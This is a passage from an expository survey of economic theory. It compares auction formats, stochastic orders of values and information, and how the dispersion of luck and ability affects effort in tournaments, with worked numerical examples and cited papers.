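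A seller may also distrust their own estimate of the distribution of values. Baik and Hwang (2022), in *Revenue Comparisons of Auctions with Ambiguity Averse Sellers*, study a seller who faces two bidders and judges each format by its lowest average revenue over a set of distributions around a best guess. If values are independent and identically distributed under that best guess, the first-price auction does at least as well as the second-price and all-pay auctions. It collects relatively more from a bidder who faces a weak rival, which helps when low values are more common than the seller expected. With affiliated values, the effect of correlation opposes this advantage, and the ranking can go either way. *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond* (2026) also favours the first-price auction on a worst-case criterion when the object is worth the same to every bidder.

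### Unlike bidders and several objects

If bidders' values come from different distributions, a first-price auction may not give the object to the person who values it most, and it can raise more or less revenue on average than a second-price auction. Suppose everyone knows that one bidder's value is 2, while the other's is uniform from 0 to 1. In the second-price auction, the stronger bidder wins and pays ½ on average. In the first-price auction, the stronger bidder bids 1 to be sure of winning, if the rival bids close to the rival's own value. Now suppose one bidder's value is known to be 1 and the other's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The second-price auction yields ½ on average and the first-price auction only ¼, because the first bidder often bids zero in the hope that the rival's value is zero.

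Making the winner pay a bid based on their own value does not always minimise risk, even if the seller can ensure that the highest-value bidder wins. Bojko and colleagues give an example with two bidders, in which one bidder's value has the cdf v and the other's has the cdf v². Average revenue is 5/12 under every payment rule they compare, but a rule that sometimes charges the first bidder when the second gets the object reduces the variance from 0.0153 to 0.0127.

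With several identical objects, a seller can reduce the variation in revenue further by making one winner's payment fall when another's rises. Suppose three bidders with uniform values compete for two objects, and B is again the second-highest value. If the highest-value bidder pays (2 − B)/4 and the second-highest pays B/4, revenue is always ½. But the highest-value bidder may pay more than the object is worth to them.

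Governments selling bonds usually choose between two simpler rules, under which either each winner pays their own bid or all winners pay the highest losing bid. Bojko and colleagues prove that revenue has lower variance when winners pay their own bids, extending a 2025 result by Pekeč and Smilgins to any common distribution of independent values. They leave open whether the ranking holds for every convex measure of risk, as it does when a single object is sold.

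## When values, ability or luck become more dispersed

The comparisons so far mostly change the rules, not the participants. But bidders' values can also rise or become more alike, and luck can matter more in a tournament. A stochastic order that ranks the distributions of values or luck may not rank the resulting bids or effort. In an auction with two bidders, a second-order improvement in values produces a first-order increase in first-price and all-pay bids. In a tournament, riskier luck can leave effort unchanged or even raise it.

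### Higher values

Let V(p) be the quantile function of values in a symmetric auction with n bidders. The first-price bid at quantile p is a weighted average of the value quantiles below p. The all-pay bid is the first-price bid times the probability of winning, pⁿ⁻¹, or

a(p) = ∫ V(s) · (n − 1)sⁿ⁻² ds, with s running from 0 to p.

If values rise in the first-order sense, V rises at every quantile. Because the weights on V are never negative, bids in both formats also rise at every quantile. The first-price seller's revenue and the all-pay seller's total revenue rise in the first-order sense too.

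This compares bidders of the same rank, who now have higher values. A bidder whose own value has not changed may bid less. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values uniform from 0 to 1, and the upper half of the distribution then changes from uniform on ½ to 1 to uniform on ¾ to 1. A bidder with value ¾ used to bid 0.375, the average of the rival values below ¾. That bidder now bids 0.25, because no rival has a value between ½ and ¾. The bid at quantile ¾ rises from 0.375 to 0.4375.

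A bidder in a first-price auction raises a bid to overtake rivals with similar values. The incentive to do so depends on the reverse hazard rate f(v)/F(v), the density of rival values at v divided by the probability that a rival's value is below v. If the distribution changes without lowering this ratio at any value, the bid at each value rises or stays the same. This condition is stronger than first-order dominance, and the example violates it because the ratio drops to zero between ½ and ¾.

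Hopkins and Kornienko (2007), in *Cross and Double Cross*, find that bidders with low values bid less in the all-pay auction even when values increase in the stronger sense of likelihood ratio dominance. This means that the new density divided by the old one rises with value. Bidders with high values bid more, as does every bidder in the first-price auction. For example, let the cdf of two bidders' values change from v to v². The all-pay bid at value v changes from v²/2 to 2v³/3, which is lower for values below ¾. Adding a third bidder while keeping values uniform would change the bid at each value in the same way. When the distribution changes, however, the bid at every quantile p rises, from p²/2 to (2/3)p^1.5.

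Comparing bids by rank also helps when bidders differ. Hopkins (2007), in *Rank-Based Methods for the Analysis of Auctions*, shows that if one bidder's values are stochastically higher than a rival's, that bidder bids more than the rival at every rank, and that this comparison requires weaker conditions than comparing their bids at each value.

### Two bidders with more similar values

With two bidders, the weight (n − 1)sⁿ⁻² is 1 at every quantile. The all-pay bid at quantile p is then the integral of V from 0 to p, which is also the integral in the quantile test for second-order dominance. The first-price bid is that integral divided by p. New values therefore second-order dominate the old ones exactly when the new bids first-order dominate the old bids in both formats, meaning that they are at least as high at every quantile.

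This is because bidders base their bids on the rival values below their own. Making values less dispersed raises the average of the lowest values, so a bidder at any rank faces stiffer competition from rivals with lower values.

The table compares values uniform from 0 to 1 with values uniform from ¼ to ¾.

| | Values from 0 to 1 | Values from ¼ to ¾ |
|---|---|---|
| First-price bid at quantile p, 2 bidders | p/2 | ¼ + p/4 |
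| All-pay bid at quantile p, 2 bidders | p²/2 | p/4 + p²/4 |
| Average revenue, 2 bidders | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| First-price bid at quantile p, 3 bidders | 2p/3 | ¼ + p/3 |
| All-pay bid at quantile p, 3 bidders | 2p³/3 | p²/4 + p³/3 |
| Average revenue, 3 bidders | ½ | ½ |

With two bidders, less dispersed values produce higher bids at every quantile below the top, where the bids are equal. Every first-price seller would therefore choose the pair of bidders with less dispersed values.

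The conclusion is weaker for a second-price auction. Bids equal values, so they improve only in the second-order sense. The price, which is the lower of the two values, also improves in that sense. Its average rises from 1/3 to 5/12, but the highest possible price falls from 1 to ¾.

### Why a third bidder changes the result

With three bidders, the two first-price bid functions cross at p = ¾, where both equal ½. Above that quantile, the more dispersed values produce higher bids. The all-pay bid functions cross at the same quantile because each is the corresponding first-price function multiplied by p².

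The weights now rise with s, so a bid depends more on the stronger of the rivals below. In general, bids rise at every quantile exactly when the *highest* of the n − 1 rival values improves in the second-order sense. With two bidders, the highest rival value is a single draw, but with three it is the higher of two draws, which averages 2/3 when values are uniform from 0 to 1 and 7/12 when they are uniform from ¼ to ¾. Because the highest rival value has a lower mean when values are less dispersed, its distribution cannot be second-order dominant in that case.

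With three bidders in this example, more dispersed values leave average revenue unchanged but make the first-price seller's revenue riskier, in the sense of the convex order. A risk-averse seller would therefore prefer bidders with less dispersed values. With ten bidders, the greater dispersion raises average revenue from 0.66 to 0.82.

Hopkins and Kornienko find that a decrease in dispersion can make bidders with high values bid less in both formats, even under a refinement of second-order dominance. For example, a bidder with value 1 who faces two rivals is certain to win, and in either format bids the expected maximum of the rivals' values. This bid is 0.67 if values are uniform from 0 to 1, but 0.63 if they have the density 6v(1 − v), which concentrates them around ½.

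### How bidders and sellers share the gains from dispersion

When bidders' values become more dispersed, the highest value usually rises, and so does the total gain from selling the object. Under revenue equivalence, the seller on average receives the second-highest value, and the winner on average keeps the difference between the two highest. With two bidders, the second-highest value is also the lowest, so a mean-preserving spread cannot raise average revenue or lower the winner's average profit.

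In *Information Variability Impacts in Auctions*, Jia, Harstad and Rothkopf study the effect of adding independent noise to each bidder's value. With two bidders, the noise never lowers the winner's average profit. With more bidders, they prove the same result if the original density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, as it is for the normal, uniform and exponential distributions. Without such a condition, the winner's average profit can fall. In a simulation with 50 bidders and strongly skewed lognormal values, adding normal noise reduced the average gap between the top two values from 8.49 to 7.57.

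The seller can lose as well. In another of their simulations, three bidders had lognormal values averaging 10, and the noise usually lowered a value but occasionally raised it enormously. The noise raised the average value by 1, yet the average second-highest value fell from 8.25 to 3.69. The seller gains little from one bidder's very high value if the other two bidders' values have fallen.

A log-concave density guarantees that added noise makes values larger in the dispersive order, which is stronger than the convex order. If X and Y have quantile functions Q and R, X is more dispersed than Y in this order when

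Q(p′) − Q(p) ≥ R(p′) − R(p) for every p′ > p.

If X is more dispersed than Y in the dispersive order, every pair of quantiles is at least as far apart under X as under Y. Drawing the same quantiles from both distributions shows that the gap between the highest and second-highest draws is also at least as large under X, for any number of bidders. If the means are equal, the dispersive order implies the convex order.

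### When the seller controls the information

A seller can make bidders' estimates of their own values more dispersed by giving them information. Buyers of a new flat may all expect to value it about equally until they see the plans, which raise some buyers' estimates and lower others'. Ganuza and Penalva (2010), in *Signal Orderings Based on Dispersion and the Supply of Private Information*, rank signals by how much they spread out these estimates. One signal has greater *integral precision* than another if its estimates are larger in the convex order, and greater *supermodular precision* if they are larger in the dispersive order.

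Suppose true values are uniform from 0 to 1. If bidders learn nothing, each bids ½ in a second-price auction and the seller receives ½. If they learn their values exactly, average revenue is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 1/3 with two bidders, ½ with three and 3/5 with four. Information therefore lowers average revenue with two bidders, leaves it unchanged with three and raises it with four or more.

The convex order is the natural starting point because it follows from David Blackwell's usual definition of better information, under which every decision-maker prefers the more informative signal. This order is enough for two results that Ganuza and Penalva report: a more precise signal makes the allocation more efficient, and the seller provides less information than is efficient.

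If information is costly, though, the second result needs a stronger order. Suppose four bidders in a second-price auction each have a value of 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability. At first, bidders learn only whether their value is 4, so a bidder whose value is lower expects it to be 1. The seller can then let bidders learn their exact values.

| Four bidders | Learn only whether the value is 4 | Learn the exact value |
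|---|---|---|
| Winner's expected value, on average | 3.41 | 3.58 |
| Revenue, on average | 2.22 | 2.59 |
| Winner's profit, on average | 1.19 | 0.99 |

The extra information splits an estimate of 1 into values of 0 and 2, so it is more precise in the convex order. It adds 0.17 to the total gain from trade but 0.37 to revenue, because the best losing bidder is now more likely to expect at least 2. If the information costs 0.25, the seller will provide it even though it costs more than it adds to the total gain.

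The dispersive order does not apply here, because the distance between the middle and top estimates falls from 3 to 2. When it does apply, the winner's profit cannot fall, so the seller's gain from information is at most the total gain. Ganuza and Penalva (2006) also use the order in an earlier working paper, *On Information and Competition in Private Value Auctions*, to show that information and competition are complements. Both the efficient precision and the precision that the seller prefers increase with the number of bidders, and they converge as that number grows without limit.

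These results depend on buyers reacting differently to the same facts. If news moves everyone's estimate in the same direction, as when a survey finds oil under a tract of land, it need not increase the differences between bidders. Ganuza and Penalva contrast their results with those of Milgrom and Weber for affiliated values, where a seller maximises average revenue by committing to publish all its information.

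Better information can shift the average action as well as spread actions out. Mekonnen and Leal Vizcaíno (2018), in *Bayesian Comparative Statics*, study environments with complementarities, such as games in which higher actions by some players lead others to raise theirs. They give conditions under which a more precise signal for one player spreads out every player's actions and raises the average, and other conditions under which the average falls.

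### Why near-ties matter in tournaments

In the tournament model of Lazear and Rosen, a player's output is effort plus luck, and prizes depend on the rank of output. Players cannot choose how much risk to take, unlike when noise was free. They draw their luck independently from the same distribution, which has density f. If luck is variable enough and the cost of effort rises steeply enough, identical players all choose the same fixed effort e. Equilibrium effort is then a single number, so the distributions to compare are those of luck.

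Suppose two players compete for a prize of 1 and one of them works slightly harder. This changes the result only if that player would otherwise have lost by a tiny margin. With equal efforts, the density of such near-ties is the integral of f(x)², so equilibrium effort satisfies

c′(e) = ∫ f(x)² dx.

If luck is uniform from −1 to 1, the integral is ½, so an extra 0.01 of effort adds about half a percentage point to the chance of winning.

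Riskier luck can make near-ties more common. Suppose luck is uniform between −1 and 1, and then values between −½ and ½ are ruled out, leaving it uniform over the rest of the range. Its variance rises from 1/3 to 7/12, but the integral of its squared density doubles to 1. Because luck now falls in two narrower ranges, near-ties are more likely and each player has more reason to work. This might describe salespeople who either land a major client or do not.

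For n players and any prize schedule, let d(p) = f(Q(p)) be the density of luck at quantile p. A little more effort moves a player at quantile p up the ranking at the rate d(p), and each step up raises the expected prize at the rate Φ′(p), where Φ is the benefit function. Averaging over luck gives

c′(e) = ∫ Φ′(p) · d(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

Under winner-take-all, Φ′(p) = (n − 1)pⁿ⁻². The weight shifts towards high values of p as n grows, because a player with ordinary luck has little chance of beating everyone.

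### Riskier luck without lower effort

Economists commonly say that more noise reduces effort. In *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) ask what "more noise" must mean for this to be true. They compare distributions of luck from −1 to 1, including a triangular one that peaks at zero (density 1 − |x|), a uniform one, and a V-shaped one that peaks at both ends (density |x|). The triangular distribution second-order dominates the uniform one, which second-order dominates the V-shaped one.

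The table gives the marginal return to effort, c′(e). The last two rows describe very large tournaments in which every winner gets a prize of 1.

| | Triangular | Uniform | V-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of luck | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 2 or 3 players, one prize | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 4 players, one prize | 0.614 | 0.500 | 0.714 |
| 10 players, one prize | 0.401 | 0.500 | 0.887 |
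| Top tenth win | 0.447 | 0.500 | 0.894 |
| Top half win | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0 |

Although V-shaped luck has three times the variance of triangular luck, it produces the same effort with two or three players and more effort with four or more. Many players have nearly the best possible luck under V-shaped luck, so a near-tie for first place is likely, whereas hardly anyone does under triangular luck, and the leader is often some way ahead. If the top half win instead, effort matters most for players near the median. V-shaped luck puts almost nobody there, so the incentive to work disappears.

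Drugov and Ryvkin plot the one-prize tournaments for an effort cost of x²/2, which is too low for the equilibrium to hold in some cases. For example, when luck has a V-shaped distribution, effort would cost each of four players about 0.255, more than their expected winnings of 0.25. With a steeper cost of 5x², effort is a tenth of the marginal return in the table, and the rankings are the same.

Drugov and Ryvkin instead use the dispersive order. They prove that one distribution of luck produces lower effort than another, for every number of players and every prize schedule, exactly when it is more dispersed in this order. One direction follows from the formula for c′(e). The density d(p) is 1/Q′(p), so d is lower at every p when quantiles are further apart. Since Φ′ is never negative, this lowers c′(e) and therefore effort. For the other direction, if d is higher at some quantile under the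 supposedly noisier distribution, the organiser of a large enough tournament can place the cut-off between winning and losing there, and that distribution then produces more effort.

The belief that variance reduces effort probably comes from the distributions that economists usually assume. Doubling every deviation from the mean in a normal or uniform distribution raises its variance and also makes it larger in the dispersive order. Changing a distribution's shape, however, can raise its variance without making it larger in the dispersive order. The dispersive order cannot rank two different distributions on the same finite range, so it ranks none of the three in the table.

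For winner-take-all tournaments, a weaker condition is enough. If the integral of d from p to 1 is at least as high under one distribution of luck as under another for every p, effort is also at least as high for any number of players, because the weights pⁿ⁻² never fall as p rises. Drugov and Ryvkin call this condition first-order quantile stochastic dominance. It ranks V-shaped luck above uniform luck. Integrating once more gives a version that ranks V-shaped luck above triangular luck.

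With two players, the integral of f² does not depend on where the density is high or low. The triangular and V-shaped densities have the same heights in a different arrangement, so they lead to the same effort. Variance, by contrast, depends on how far outcomes are from the mean. Drugov and Ryvkin therefore describe the two-player result in terms of entropy, which measures how thinly probability is spread, regardless of location.

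### More rivals and the shape of luck

The shape of luck also determines how players respond to additional rivals. In *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, Ryvkin and Drugov (2020) write the marginal return to effort as the average of f, the density of luck, evaluated at the luck of the luckiest rival. Adding a rival raises that luck in the first-order sense, so each player's effort rises if f is increasing, falls if f is decreasing, and stays the same if luck is uniform.

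Total effort can also fall as the number of players grows if luck has a heavy tail. Suppose luck exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, and costs are quadratic and steep enough for the equilibrium to exist. Ten players then exert about half as much total effort as two, because extra effort seldom changes who wins when there are ten.

Experiments have rarely varied the distribution of luck. Ryvkin and Drugov cite one exception, by List and colleagues, who used constant, increasing and decreasing densities. Individual and total effort both changed with the number of players as the theory predicts, with total effort rising under all three distributions. All three had light tails, so the experiment did not test the more surprising prediction for heavy tails.

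### Contestants with different abilities

The result based on the dispersive order can fail when players differ in ability. Suppose one of two players is known to be abler by 2 units of output, and the difference in their luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The marginal return to effort is only 0.054, because the contest is rarely close. Doubling the standard deviation raises the return to 0.121. For equally able players, the same change would halve it, from 0.399 to 0.199. Drugov and Ryvkin conclude that their result holds for small differences in ability but can reverse for large ones.

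Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2022), in *Simple equilibria in general contests*, allow two players' abilities to come from different distributions. Both players know the distributions, but neither knows either player's actual ability, so ability works like luck. Both choose the same effort in equilibrium, even if one is expected to be much more able. A near-tie is equally likely from either player's point of view, so the marginal return to effort is the same for both.

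If output is effort plus ability and the prize is 1, equilibrium effort satisfies

c′(e) = ∫ f₁(x)f₂(x) dx.

Bastani and colleagues point out that this has the form of an expected utility, with the density f₂, averaged over player 1's ability, in place of the utility function. A spread of player 1's ability raises effort if f₂ is strictly convex over the relevant range and lowers it if f₂ is strictly concave. A first-order increase in player 1's ability raises effort if f₂ is increasing and lowers it if f₂ is decreasing.

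In one example of a spread, player 2's ability is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and player 1's is uniform from ½ to 1½. With a cost of x²/2, each player exerts effort of 0.38. Widening player 1's distribution to run from 0 to 2 keeps its mean the same but raises each player's effort to 0.43. Because the exponential density is convex, the spread adds more near-ties at low abilities than it removes at middling ones. The wider uniform distribution is also larger in the dispersive order. An increase in that order guarantees lower effort when every player's luck changes together, but not when only one player's does.

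Bastani and colleagues also show that making contestants unequal can raise effort, contrary to a familiar claim. Suppose player 1's ability is uniform from ½ to 1 and player 2's is exponential, both with mean ¾. Shifting player 1's range down by 1/16 makes the players unequal on average but raises each player's effort from 0.499 to 0.543, because player 1's ability now falls more often in the range where player 2's density is high.

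Effort can also rise when one player becomes stronger. If output is ability times effort, extra effort adds more to the output of an abler player, so near-ties at high abilities give players a stronger incentive for effort. Suppose player 2's ability is uniform between 0 and 1, and player 1's changes from uniform between ¼ and ¾ to uniform between 5/16 and 13/16. Near-ties are as common as before but occur at higher abilities, so effort rises from 0.707 to 0.75.

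Bastani and colleagues suggest that an employer could increase effort by hiring people with less predictable abilities, or by mixing experienced and inexperienced workers. To use this advice, an employer would need to know the curvature of the density of the existing worker's ability, which determines whether uncertainty about a new worker helps. This curvature is much harder to estimate than the average or variance of that ability. Greater effort may also fail to compensate for lower ability, although it does in the example with the 1/16 reduction, where the two players' efforts rise by 0.087 in total and player 1's average ability falls by 0.0625.

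The equal-effort result does not generally extend to three or more players with different distributions of ability. Each player then has to beat the best of the others, and the distribution of that opponent's ability differs from player to player, so their incentives to exert effort differ too.
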